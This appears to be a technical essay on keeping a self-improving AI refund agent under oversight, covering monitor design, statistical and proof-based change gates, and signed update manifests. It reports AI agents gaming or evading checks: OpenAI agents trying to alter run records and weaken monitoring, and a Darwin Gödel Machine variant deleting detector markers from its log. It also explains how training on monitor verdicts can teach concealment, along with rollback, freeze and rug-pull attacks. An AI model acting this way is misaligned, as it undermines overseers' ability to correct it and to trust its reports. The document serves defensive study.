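Developers have their own reasons to keep a model's written reasoning readable. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call its monitorability an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. *Monitoring Monitorability* cites earlier work in which reading this reasoning caught models cheating during reinforcement learning. The reasoning can also show whether a model has noticed that it is being evaluated and acts differently as a result.

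According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessor, and OpenAI reports a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal workloads. Their reasoning was still transparent in those cases, and METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

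None of this establishes the cause of the decline. A model that solves a harder problem without written working may simply have become more capable, without any grader having punished it for what it wrote. But the decline makes any further pressure on the traces more harmful. A simple precaution for the retailer is to give the reward program only the final decision and the refund's eventual outcome, with none of the reasoning. If a general-purpose model does the grading, somebody has to check its prompt, since an engineer may include the whole trace for convenience.

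### How much a verdict can teach

The observer's verdict can shape a new version without being part of the reward. The retailer might save 8 checkpoints during training and deploy the one the observer scores best. That choice has 8 possible results, so it passes at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information from the observer to the agent.

A reward passes far more. If the observer flags 3 per cent of attempts, each verdict carries on average

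−0.03 × log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 × log₂ 0.97 ≈ 0.19 bits

Over 10,000 attempts, that adds up to as much as 1,900 bits, and a training run may include many more attempts. Training will not absorb all of this information, but the reward acts on each attempt separately, so it can build up a method of concealment in small steps, whereas a selection is limited to what training has already produced.

Selection is not harmless. Picking one of 8 candidates can make any property up to 8 times as likely as it is in a typical candidate. Suppose each checkpoint independently has a 5 per cent chance of hiding bad refunds well, and a checkpoint that does so gets the best score. The chance that the retailer deploys one is then

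1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34 per cent

Repeating the selection also passes more information. Over twenty rounds, with 8 new candidates trained from the previous winner each time, selection can pass up to 60 bits, and the process begins to resemble slow training on the observer's score.

### Keeping some findings out of training

One remedy is for the retailer to use one monitor in training and reserve a second for measuring the result. Neither the reward nor the choice of checkpoint may depend on the second monitor. If the first monitor raises fewer flags after training but the second does not, the agent has probably learned to avoid being flagged by the first.

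The second observer gives this warning only if its mistakes differ from the first observer's, and two observers built on the same language model are likely to miss the same things. A strongly reward-seeking agent is another problem, because it may behave well wherever it expects any grader, including one it never encountered in training. The retailer can reduce both risks by using a different kind of measure, such as the hand check of 500 refunds.

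The second, held-back observer also becomes less reliable with use. If it blocks a release and the engineers retrain until a version passes, they are using it to select versions. If each bad version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64 per cent. The engineers should count each time the observer's results changed what they did next.

If the retailer has access to the model's weights, it can also run probes on a frozen copy. An engineer saves the model, trains the probe on the copy's activations, and never trains the agent on the probe's output. Probes can pick up what the written reasoning leaves out. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, activations showed signs that the model was aware of being graded, even where the prompt did not mention grading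 and the model never wrote about it.

A frozen copy stays accurate only as long as the agent does not change. If the retailer installs a new model in the refund agent, the new model's activations may mean something different, so the engineer has to train and check the probe again. Freezing also does not prevent anyone from choosing the next checkpoint by the probe's score.

The other remedies protect the agent from the observer's verdicts. If the retailer trains the observer, the observer also needs protection, because its reports can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the retailer rewards the observer for forecasting how many late-parcel claims staff will refuse next week. A forecast of 400 may lead staff to refuse more claims than they otherwise would, so the observer could score well by steering them.

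Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a way round this in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An oracle, in their sense, is an AI system that only answers questions. Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only on occasions when nobody reads the answer:

reward = U × accuracy of the forecast

U is 1 if a random draw has sealed the answer and 0 if people read it. The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing them. A sealed answer can't influence them, and its reward depends only on accuracy. The oracle doesn't know in advance whether an answer will be sealed, so its best policy is to forecast every time as though nobody will read it.

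The main drawback is that the method produces little data. If the retailer seals one weekly forecast in ten, it gets about 5 scored forecasts a year, and staff have no warning in those weeks. The sealed forecasts also describe weeks in which nobody reads them, so they may be wrong once staff act on them. The method needs an outcome that somebody can measure without opening the sealed answer. It also removes only the observer's incentive to steer, so staff who read a forecast may still react to it, and their reactions may reach the agent.

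### The case for using the findings

Holding back the observer's findings can cost money. If the observer correctly finds that the agent pays 20 undeserved refunds a day, averaging 40 euros each, the agent's owner loses 24,000 euros for every month in which nobody uses the finding. Training against a fault is the standard response when a model misbehaves, and a monitor that catches cheating is of little use if its owner does nothing about the cheating. On this view, holding findings back wastes the best information available for fixing the model.

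Engineers can still use a finding without rewarding the agent for avoiding flags. For example, someone might read the 20 cases and find that the agent accepts a photograph of a parcel as proof that the customer returned it. The retailer could propose a rule requiring the carrier's scan, then check compliance against the carrier's records. Because the check doesn't use the observer's flags, the agent gains nothing by avoiding them.

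That works when a person can find the fault's cause. Some faults are spread across a network's weights, and more training may then be the only practical repair. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may teach a model only what graders reward in particular situations, without changing its underlying preferences. The fault would then stop showing up in tests but remain in the model.

The decision to train on the observer's verdicts should depend on what the retailer could still measure afterwards. Bad refunds eventually show up in carrier records, repeat claims and hand checks, so the retailer would find out within weeks if the agent had merely learned to avoid flags. Training on some of those verdicts is therefore probably acceptable. But the observer may be the only way to detect a fault such as the agent lying about its reasons, in which case training on its verdicts would leave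 the retailer with no way to check the repaired agent.

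## Deciding whether a proposed parameter change may be adopted

The observer has proposed lowering the escalation threshold from 0.7 to 0.6, and the gate needs a test for accepting or refusing the change. A proposal is usually based on a few episodes. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of programming agents that learn from their own work, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can overgeneralise from a success, while a failure can contain a useful diagnosis. The episodes behind a proposal are therefore weak evidence of its value, but collecting better evidence delays any benefit.

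### Frozen, bounded and gated parameters

Few organisations could afford to test every small adjustment this way, so the designer first sorts the parameters. A frozen parameter cannot change while the current version of the agent is in service. A bounded parameter can change automatically within preset limits. A gated parameter changes only when the gate adopts a proposal. The retailer might sort its parameters like this:

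| Parameter | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Frozen | Nobody can predict the effect of an update by reading it, so a new model counts as a new agent |
| 50-euro payment limit | Frozen | It caps the loss from any one mistake |
| Time the agent waits for an order record, now 5 seconds | Bounded, 3 to 8 seconds | The database's speed varies by the hour, and a poor value does little damage |
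| Escalation threshold | Gated | It determines how many requests reach a person |
| Standing instructions | Gated | One new sentence can affect every decision |

Zhou and colleagues give a reason for treating changes to weights more strictly than changes to notes or instructions. The deeper a change goes into an agent, the more decisions it can influence, and the harder it becomes to reverse the change or trace an effect to it.

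Each parameter needs a fixed range as well as a limit on the size of each change. With only a limit of 0.05 per change, four changes could take a threshold from 0.7 to 0.5. Bounding parameters individually also does not test how they combine. Ten bounded parameters have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of highest and lowest values, and a designer who tests only the middle of each range may miss a bad combination.

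Whether a change needs approval can also depend on its direction. Lowering the threshold sends more requests to people, so the retailer might allow automatic decreases down to 0.65 but send every increase through the gate. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* similarly lets a program tighten a policy without human approval. But a tighter setting is not always safer, because staff who receive 700 doubtful requests a day instead of 300 may start approving them without reading them.

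### Approving a plan of changes in advance

Makers of medical software face the same problem under stricter rules. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This is slow for makers who want to retrain their software several times a year. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the agency review a set of future changes once, together with the device.

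The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely impact. A change that follows an authorised plan needs no further submission. According to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Congress explicitly authorised the FDA in 2022 to accept such plans, although the agency had already been doing so for some time.

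The version that the current text replaced, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes the three parts of a plan in detail. The retailer could write one for its threshold:

| Part of the plan | What it contains | The retailer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | The specific changes and the performance they must reach | The threshold may move between 0.60 and 0.75 |
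| Modification Protocol | The steps for handling data, retraining, testing and updating, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand | Test on fresh cases, and adopt only if wrongful refusals rise by less than one percentage point |
| Impact Assessment | Benefits, risks and how the maker will reduce the risks | The staff's queue may double, so extra staff are on call |

Fixing the acceptance criteria beforehand stops a maker from choosing a criterion that its results already meet. The FDA also wants test data that was not used to train the algorithm, generally from different sites. At the retailer, the test data could be requests from weeks or countries that the observer has not read about.

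Under the law behind the plans, a manufacturer can seek clearance by comparing its device with one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under that plan. The retailer should likewise test each proposal against the original agent as well as the current one. If the gate compared each change only with the previous version and accepted any that raised the error rate by less than one percentage point, ten accepted changes could take the rate from 1 per cent to almost 11 per cent.

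Even with a plan in place, some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). In August 2026 the IMDRF, an international group of regulators, published its own guidance, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. It assumes that the software's intended use stays the same (Medmarc, *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2026). Similarly, a plan for changing the refund agent's threshold could not also allow the agent to approve loans.

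The FDA's 2024 guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make, but much of it is tailored to conventional machine learning. The agency has not settled how it will treat language models. Its August 2026 discussion paper covers generative and agentic devices, which may keep adjusting after deployment, but sets no policy, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The retailer example shows the difficulty, because a plan can list every threshold between 0.60 and 0.75 but not every sentence that someone might add to the standing instructions.

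### Keeping the proposer away from the gate

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. The Darwin version uses tests instead of proofs. It scores each new variant on programming tasks and keeps an archive of variants to build on.

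In one experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop claiming that it had used tools when it had not. Their detector looked for certain markers in the agent's log. One variant scored high by removing the markers from the log instead of fixing the fault, so it did not need to alter the detector. The researchers could find this out because they had kept a record of each variant's changes.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's self-modification into stages that include proposing, evaluating and committing a change. If the agent can redesign its own structure, the process can also optimise any safety check inside that structure, which the paper calls "optimizer-optimizee collapse". No variant of the agent has to intend this, because a search for higher scores keeps whatever raises the score.

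A system may also have a check that fails on the route by which changes are made. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on the route by which Hermes, an open-source agent, modifies itself, and its security scanner blocked one. Their survey rates 17 of 25 combinations of component and stage as critical threats without an effective defence. Those ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they apply to agents that change themselves without human approval at each step, which excludes systems with a gate that requires a person's signature.

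At the retailer, keeping the observer away from the gate means protecting more than the program that makes the decision:

- The observer must not choose the test cases. The 50 request numbers attached to its proposal tell the gate where to look, but the observer picked them, so they cannot be the evidence for acceptance.
- It should not be able to read the test cases either, or it could tailor a proposal to them.
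- It must not be able to edit the traces and refund outcomes that the gate uses for scoring.
- It must not be able to delete a refusal from the records, because it could then submit the same proposal again as if it were new.

### The Self-Healing Harness

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate of this kind in September 2026 and counted what it rejected. The agent writes rules for itself in plain language, and a separate program determines which of them last. The model's weights stay fixed. The system repeats four steps:

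1. Detect: after each turn, an evaluation service scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 for task completion and coherence. The harness reacts if a score drops more than 0.15 below its peak, or if the peak is still under 0.5 after ten readings without a meaningful gain. It then checks the latest tool calls, and records the session as a failure case only if a more specific measure also shows a fault.
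2. Notice: the harness puts its finding in a workspace outside the conversation.
3. Heal: the agent reads the notice, examines what went wrong and writes a candidate rule.
4. Validate: the gate reruns earlier sessions with the rule in force, scores them again, and either keeps the rule or retires it.

Unlike a strict replay from stored answers, these reruns call the live model. Each round uses at most three failure cases that resemble the one behind the rule, and at most two protected cases. Let Δ be the score in the rerun minus the score originally recorded. The gate keeps the rule if both conditions hold:

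Δ ≥ 0.05 on the target measure, in at least one failure case

Δ > −0.05 on every measure, in every case

A rule that repairs its target by 0.30 still fails if it lowers one other score by 0.05.

When a task would take too many resources to rerun, the harness applies the rule for the next three sessions and keeps it if the failure has stopped or its rate has fallen by at least 5 percentage points. This "forward trial" uses no protected cases, so it cannot detect damage elsewhere. If there are no earlier sessions for comparison, the harness sets the earlier failure rate to 100%, which makes the trial easy to pass.

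Candidate rules are in force while the harness tests them. This is harmless in a simulation, but at the retailer a forward trial would affect real customers before the gate had approved the rule. The retailer would have to authorise each trial as a separate, temporary change.

### What the gate rejected

Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the harness in 16 matched runs. They used four models on four sets of tasks, which covered everyday apps, command-line work, and customer service for an airline and a shop. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the harness kept 1,244 and retired 1,062. Reruns accounted for 383 of the rejections:

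| Result of the rerun | Rejected rules |
|---|---|
| The rule improved its target but damaged something that had worked | 211 (55%) |
| The rule did not improve its target | 172 (45%) |

A gate that checked only whether a rule fixed its target would have accepted all 211 rules. The refund agent could easily produce the rule "Ask for the carrier's scan before paying", which would stop refunds for parcels that customers never sent back but would also block refunds to customers whose parcels never arrived and who have no scan to show.

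The true rate of such damage may be higher than the figures suggest, because two protected cases catch very little of it. If a rule spoils one in ten of the requests the agent used to handle well, there is an 81 per cent chance (0.9²) that both cases will miss the damage. It would take 29 cases to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The harness also takes its protected cases from sessions where something else went wrong, and protects the measures on which the agent did well in those sessions. The retailer should add ordinary requests that the agent handled well from start to finish.

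But some of the 211 rejections may be due to noise. An agent's results vary from run to run, and the gate compares a new run with an old score. It selected the failure cases for their low scores and the protected measures for their high ones. Even without a new rule, the low scores would tend to rise on a second run and the high ones to fall, because of regression to the mean. A rule that has no effect can therefore appear to repair its target and damage something else. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that random variation can affect scores near the margin, and they did not measure how often reruns agree. Some of the drops were much larger than the margin, including one of 0.60 in task completion.

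The retailer can largely avoid this problem by running every case twice from the same starting point, once with the proposed rule and once without, and comparing the two new results.

Most accepted rules faced a weaker test than a rerun. The harness used reruns to decide only about 800 of the 2,306 proposals and, according to the paper, used forward trials for the rest. On the command-line tasks, where reruns were impossible, the harness accepted all 70 proposals.

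### Whether the harness helped

The agents' average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs. Most of the differences were small, and only two were statistically clear. In the larger of those two comparisons, with GPT-5.6 Terra on 166 app tasks, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The share of tasks that an agent completed on all four attempts was higher in 12 pairs and equal in the other four.

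These results do not establish that the gate caused the improvement. The agents with the harness also received notices about their failures and wrote rules, and both might have helped even without a test for accepting the rules. Tayebati and colleagues designed a comparison in which every rule took effect immediately, but they did not run it and call it the main missing experiment.

The harness cost 72 per cent more to run than the plain agent, and tasks took about 1.7 to 7 times as long, mostly because the agent had to wait for its scores. A retailer could avoid much of that delay by evaluating proposals overnight.

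### Good rules that do harm together

In one run, the harness went from improving the agent's score to lowering it, even though every rule had passed the gate. Tayebati and colleagues divided the app tasks for GPT-5.6 Luna into four consecutive quarters. In the first quarter, the agent had an average of 13 active rules and scored 0.017 higher than the agent without the harness. By the last quarter, it had 70 rules and scored 0.016 lower.

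The researchers could not tell whether the rules contradicted each other or took up too much of the model's attention. The text the model processed per turn had grown from 1.5 to 2.5 times the plain agent's. This was not the usual result, since three of the five runs with detailed records trended upward.

The harness checks for accumulated damage by rerunning all its recorded cases with all active rules in force, and fails the set if any measure in any case drops by 0.05 or more. This check could not have caught this decline because it covers only recorded failures, while the decline was spread over all tasks, and the average loss was smaller than the 0.05 margin. A rerun also may not recreate the search through 70 rules that the agent faces in live use.

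A larger collection of cases would solve only part of the problem. The retailer could also limit the number of active rules, so that adding one means retiring another. Every month, it could run a random sample of requests through both the current agent and the original, then compare their average results to detect a small loss spread over many cases.

The harness is also designed for an agent that is not trying to defeat it. The agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the recorded cases or the record of accepted rules. But Tayebati and colleagues do not defend against an agent that manipulates the evaluator, stores its changes somewhere else, or writes a rule whose harm none of the measures capture. The evaluator made mistakes even without an adversary. During development, 14 per cent of the sampled explanations for its scores cited the agent's use of the harness's own tools as a fault,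 a figure that fell to 0.17 per cent after the researchers corrected the evaluator's instructions. Because these instructions can change which rules survive, they should be gated parameters too.

### Gates that demand a proof

A proof can cover every case, unlike a sample of reruns. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) applies this idea to agents that search a client's website for security holes. A contract lists the systems an agent may touch, the actions it may and may not take, its budgets, and where it may send its findings. A monitor stands between the agent and the outside world and blocks any action that would break the contract.

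David and colleagues prove that the actions that get past the monitor always satisfy the contract, whatever the agent attempts, and they checked the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. The result depends on every relevant action passing through the monitor. They then consider changes to the system itself. Let G be a state of the system and p a change that turns it into p(G). The change is *contract-preserving* if

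Safe(G) implies Safe(p(G)), for every G

Any sequence of changes then keeps the system within its contract, on three assumptions:

1. The system starts in a safe state.
2. Every change is contract-preserving.
3. A system in a safe state can produce only behaviour that satisfies the contract.

The proof is by induction on the changes. A system that starts safe stays safe after the first change, then after the second, and so on, and by the third assumption a safe system behaves well. Most of the work is in showing that the assumptions hold for a real system, and David and colleagues say that the theorem by itself is not a guarantee. In their concrete example, "safe" means only that the monitor is on.

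At the retailer, the contract might forbid payments over 50 euros without a person's approval, with a monitor in front of the payment service. A new threshold leaves the monitor in place, so it preserves the contract, and the gate can establish this without testing any requests. A new tool that issues vouchers without passing through the monitor would fail this check. However, an agent that paid every undeserved 45-euro refund would still satisfy the contract, so the proof doesn't show whether 0.6 is a better threshold than 0.7.

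Proofs can also help with changes to the contract itself. Under David and colleagues' definition, a contract that *refines* another must permit no additional targets, actions, spending or disclosures, keep every existing prohibition, and count costs and disclosures in the same way. Any behaviour that satisfies the new contract then also satisfies the old one. A gate could use this definition to accept a new prohibition, such as one on refunds to a different bank account, without a long safety review. It would still need a test of usefulness, because a contract that forbids all refunds is also a refinement.

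No automated method can decide, for every tool, whether it is harmless. For example, a tool might run an arbitrary program and attempt a forbidden payment if the program finishes. To certify the tool as harmless, the gate would have to determine whether the program finishes, and no method can do that for every program. The gate can reject tools it cannot analyse, although this excludes some harmless ones, or it can confine them so that the monitor can still observe everything they do.

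### Gates that use statistics

The quality of refund decisions is a matter of frequencies, so the gate needs statistics to judge it. The main precedent is the *Seldonian algorithm*, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues introduced in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). The user defines a measure of harm, g, that is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and sets a tolerated probability of error, δ. The algorithm must satisfy

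P(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

In a typical design, the algorithm uses one part of the data to find a promising solution and a separate part to test it. If the test cannot rule out unacceptable harm with enough confidence, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The equivalent at a gate is to keep the current parameters.

Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the requests that score between 0.6 and 0.7. With the new threshold, staff would decide these requests, and busy staff might refuse more honest customers. The retailer decides that a rise of one percentage point would be unacceptable, so

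g = staff's rate of wrongful refusals − agent's rate − 0.01

The gate needs two groups of requests, or arms, one for the agent's decisions and one for the staff's. It wants at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a change that raises the rate by a full point, and an 80 per cent chance of accepting a change that has no effect on it. The standard approximation for the size of each arm is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,200

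The first two numbers are the normal distribution values for the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. Ruling out a rise of half a point would take four times as many cases, because the formula divides by the square of the permitted rise.

The retailer gets 400 requests of this kind a day, so it needs six days to fill both arms. It can give the staff copies of the requests and leave the agent's decisions in force. This avoids experimenting on customers, but staff may take less care when nothing depends on their answers. A supervisor must then check all 2,400 decisions, which takes 200 hours at five minutes each.

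### Repeated proposals and a shared error budget

A 5 per cent risk is tolerable for one proposal, but an observer can make many. As with repeated attempts to release a bad version, 20 harmful proposals that each have a 5 per cent chance of passing give a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. Even an observer that isn't malicious may keep repeating its mistake about late parcels in new proposals.

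To correct for this, the gate can divide the 5 per cent among all the proposals. With 20 proposals, each test is allowed a 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 per cent chance of passing a harmful change. The chance that any harmful change passes is then at most 5 per cent, since it cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. This holds even if the proposals resemble each other, provided that each test uses fresh cases. If the gate reuses cases, the observer can gradually learn from the verdicts which changes will pass on those cases.

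The stricter test replaces the 1.645 in the formula with 2.807, which raises the number of cases needed in each arm from about 1,200 to about 2,600. At 400 requests a day, filling both arms takes 13 days, so the gate cannot test the one proposal a week that the observer's contract allows.

The gate may not know in advance how many proposals it will receive. It can then give proposal number k a share of

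5 per cent ÷ (k × (k + 1))

The first proposal gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 and the third 0.42. The total never exceeds 5 per cent, however many proposals follow. The test is much harder for later proposals, though, and the twentieth would need about 4,000 cases per arm. The retailer might prefer to set a new budget each year and accept that the risk starts again each time.

*Statistical Gödel Machine* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies such a budget to systems that modify themselves. It replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's design with a statistical test, and the system adopts a change only if the test certifies an improvement at the chosen confidence level. In one version, a proposal uses some of the budget only when it reaches a final confirmation test. The retailer could do the same by screening proposals on old cases and saving the budget and the fresh cases for those that look promising.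 Screening cannot add to the risk of a false acceptance, because every proposal must still pass the final test before it is adopted.

The budget can change the verdict on the observer's proposal. Suppose the supervisor finds 12 wrongful refusals among the agent's 1,200 decisions and 14 among the staff's, a rise of about 0.2 percentage points. If this were the only proposal, the gate would require 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the true rise would be 0.9 points, and the change would pass. Under a budget for 20 proposals, the gate requires 99.75 per cent confidence, which raises the limit to 1.4 points, so it keeps the threshold at 0.7 for now. If the planned sample had been 2,600 cases per arm, with the same rates, the limit would have been just under one point and the proposal would have passed.

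Passing would show only that the change is unlikely to do unacceptable harm of the kind the retailer measured. Suppose the new threshold would stop all 20 of the agent's undeserved daily refunds, saving 800 euros a day. Staff would have to handle 400 more requests a day, which at three minutes each would take 20 hours and, at 30 euros an hour, cost 600 euros. Someone at the retailer has to decide whether a net gain of 200 euros a day justifies making 400 customers a day wait for a person. A threshold of 0.65 might stop most of the undeserved refunds with a shorter queue, but it would be a new proposal and need its own test and share of the error budget.

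## Signing, installing and reversing an approved change

Suppose the retailer repeats the threshold test with 2,600 new cases per arm and finds the same rates of wrongful refusals as before. This time the proposal passes, and the managers accept the longer queue. The retailer now has to install this change, and no other, in the running agent and keep a way to reverse it.

### What a signature proves

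A *hash*, the kind of short code that ActiveGraph uses to recognise a repeated request, can also identify a file. SHA-256, a common method, computes a 256-bit hash from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single 7 to a 6 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file's exact bytes.

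A *digital signature* shows who approved the file, which a hash can't do because anyone can calculate one. Each signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may know. The signer's software produces the signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the file, and the check fails if a single byte of the file has changed.

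A valid signature therefore proves that somebody with access to the manager's private key approved exactly these bytes, but not that 0.6 is a safe threshold. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) treats signed statements about AI models the same way. A signature ties a statement to an identity, and whoever relies on the statement must decide whether to trust that identity, and trust it less if one of its statements turns out to be false.

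A signature also doesn't prove that the manager knew what she was approving. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey of agents that make financial transactions, points out that the preview determines what a person believes she is authorising. If the observer wrote the preview, it could describe a change to 0.5 as a change to 0.6. The signing program should generate the preview from the bytes being signed and show the observer's explanation separately.

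Someone could also reuse a genuine signature for another purpose. Suppose the manager signs some documents to confirm that she has read them and others to order an installation. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, prevents such mix-ups by adding a label for the type of document before hashing:

hash = SHA-256(type, then a zero, then the content)

A signature on one type of document then fails the check for any other type.

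### The manifest for the new threshold

A *manifest* is a short document that describes an update in a form that a machine can process, as Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates*, explain for the built-in software of small connected devices. The retailer's signed manifest might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
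| Document type | Approval of a parameter change |
| Release | 42 |
| Scope | The live refund agent, escalation threshold only |
| Base | Release 41, hash 7c1e… |
| Change | 0.7 becomes 0.6 |
| Result | Complete parameter set after the change, hash b04d… |
| Test record | The 5,200 cases and the calculation, hash 91aa… |
| Expiry | Install by 8 March, review by 1 June |
| Signers | Any two of the operations manager, the head of fraud and the finance director |

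The base and result hashes cover the complete parameter set, including the standing instructions, the 50-euro limit and the model's weights. The weights are included because a threshold of 0.6 has a known effect only with the model that calculates the scores. The hash of the test record lets an auditor confirm later which evidence the signers had, but it doesn't improve that evidence.

The retailer can use an existing format for the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for AI models from the Open Source Security Foundation. A signer lists every file in a bundle with its hash and signs the whole list once, so swapping a file invalidates the signature. The list and signature go into a separate file, so signing a model does not alter it. *Model Signing*, a software package now at version 1.1.1,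 creates these signatures with ordinary keys, certificates or Sigstore, a service that spares signers from managing keys.

When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format in June 2025, it did not yet support custom fields. The retailer can instead add its manifest to the bundle as another file, so that the signature covers it. The standard check confirms only who signed the bundle and that nobody has altered it, so a bundle from last year would still pass. The retailer's own software has to enforce the scope, base and expiry.

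The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, deals with the question of which version is current. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1*, a scheme for distributing software tools, builds on version 1.0.36 of the framework. It relies on the framework for checking signatures and file hashes, replacing keys, numbering versions, enforcing expiry and preventing rollback to old releases. The framework divides this work among four kinds of signed file:

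- A root file lists the trusted keys.
- A targets file lists the files to install, with their hashes.
- A snapshot file records which versions belong together.
- A short-lived timestamp file identifies the latest snapshot.

The framework distributes complete files and does not check what they replace, so the retailer has to add the base check itself.

### Checks when the agent loads its parameters

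A program called the loader installs the parameters. The agent and the observer must not be able to change the loader, its records or its list of trusted keys. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), the software that carries out actions can read the list of public keys but not write to it, and every change to the list needs a separate signed approval. *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that spend money, keeps spending policies where the agent cannot write, for example in a file owned by a separate account. It accepts a policy only if its hash matches a certificate the human owner has signed.

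For release 42, the loader takes these steps:

1. Confirm that at least two people on the trusted list have signed this exact manifest, counting each person once.
2. Confirm that the document approves a parameter change and that its scope covers this agent.
3. Compare the install-by date with a clock that the agent cannot set.
4. Confirm that the release number is exactly one higher than that of the last release installed.
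5. Hash the parameter set now in use and compare it with the base hash.
6. Make the change in a copy, confirm that only the threshold differs, and compare the copy's hash with the result hash.
7. Switch the agent to the copy in a single step, between two requests, and record release 42 as installed.

The loader checks the signatures first because the other fields can't be trusted until the signatures are verified. If a check fails, the loader leaves 0.7 in force and alerts the staff. It also repeats the hash comparison each time the agent restarts, in case somebody has since edited the settings file.

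Four fields stop four different failures:

| Failure | Example at the retailer | Field that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of an old release | Somebody reinstalls release 35, which has valid signatures and a threshold of 0.8 | Release number |
| Expired approval | Nobody installs release 42 in March, and an engineer finds it in June, when the test no longer reflects the customers | Install-by date |
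| Mixed releases | A later release changes the threshold and the instructions together, but a failed copy delivers only the instructions | Result hash |
| Wrong base | A second agent uses another model with higher scores, so 0.6 would send most of its requests to staff | Base hash |

The Update Framework calls the third failure a mix-and-match attack when someone causes it by deliberately presenting a combination of files that never existed together. Each file may have a genuine signature, so checking them one by one would not reveal the mismatch.

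An attacker can also do harm by withholding a release. Suppose release 43 restores the threshold to 0.7, and someone who controls the network blocks it. Release 42 still passes every check, and the loader has no sign that a newer release exists. The framework counters this "freeze" attack with a short-lived timestamp file. A server could sign a new statement of the latest release number every day, and the loader would raise an alarm after two days without one. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these statements "heartbeats" and describes them as by far the framework's most controversial part, because they address a narrow threat. If all the retailer's machines are in one building, it may be enough for an engineer to check daily that they have the latest release.

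The server that signs the heartbeats is always online, so its key is easier to steal than a manager's and must not be able to approve changes. A thief might still use the key to announce release 999,999, making every later genuine release look out of date. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. A loader that accepts only the next number in sequence would not install release 999,999, and would still accept release 43 after 42. But the false heartbeat would set off an alarm that lasted until the retailer replaced the key.

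The loader itself can have bugs. According to a security advisory on Vulners, go-tuf, a program that implements the framework, did not properly check for old releases before version 0.3.0. An attacker could get a client to install software older than the version it already knew was available. The retailer should test its loader with deliberately faulty manifests, at least one for each check.

### A record that an attacker cannot roll back

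The check on release numbers depends on the loader's record of the last release. If someone restores the whole machine from an old backup, that record reverts too, and the loader accepts release 35 as current. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANTAGENT*, tested this kind of attack on a coding agent.

In their example, an organisation first uses its instruction file to approve an outside service, Reviewer-A, to check the security of its code. It later updates the file to bar Reviewer-A from confidential work. The attacker stops the agent, restores its files to their earlier state and lets it resume. The agent then sends confidential code to Reviewer-A. The restored file contains nothing malicious, and the organisation had once approved it.

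ElephantAgent keeps the reference hash in a ledger on other machines. Before each cycle of planning and action, a guard program hashes the agent's tool descriptions and memory, including its instructions. It requests the latest authorised hash from the ledger and includes a fresh random number in the request so that nobody can replay an old response. If the hashes differ, the agent does not run. Both the guard and the ledger run in protected hardware, which keeps the rest of the machine from altering them.

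Jin and colleagues ran the attack ten times against each of several defences. They also tried a "rug pull", in which a tool's provider gets a harmless description approved and later adds hidden instructions to it.

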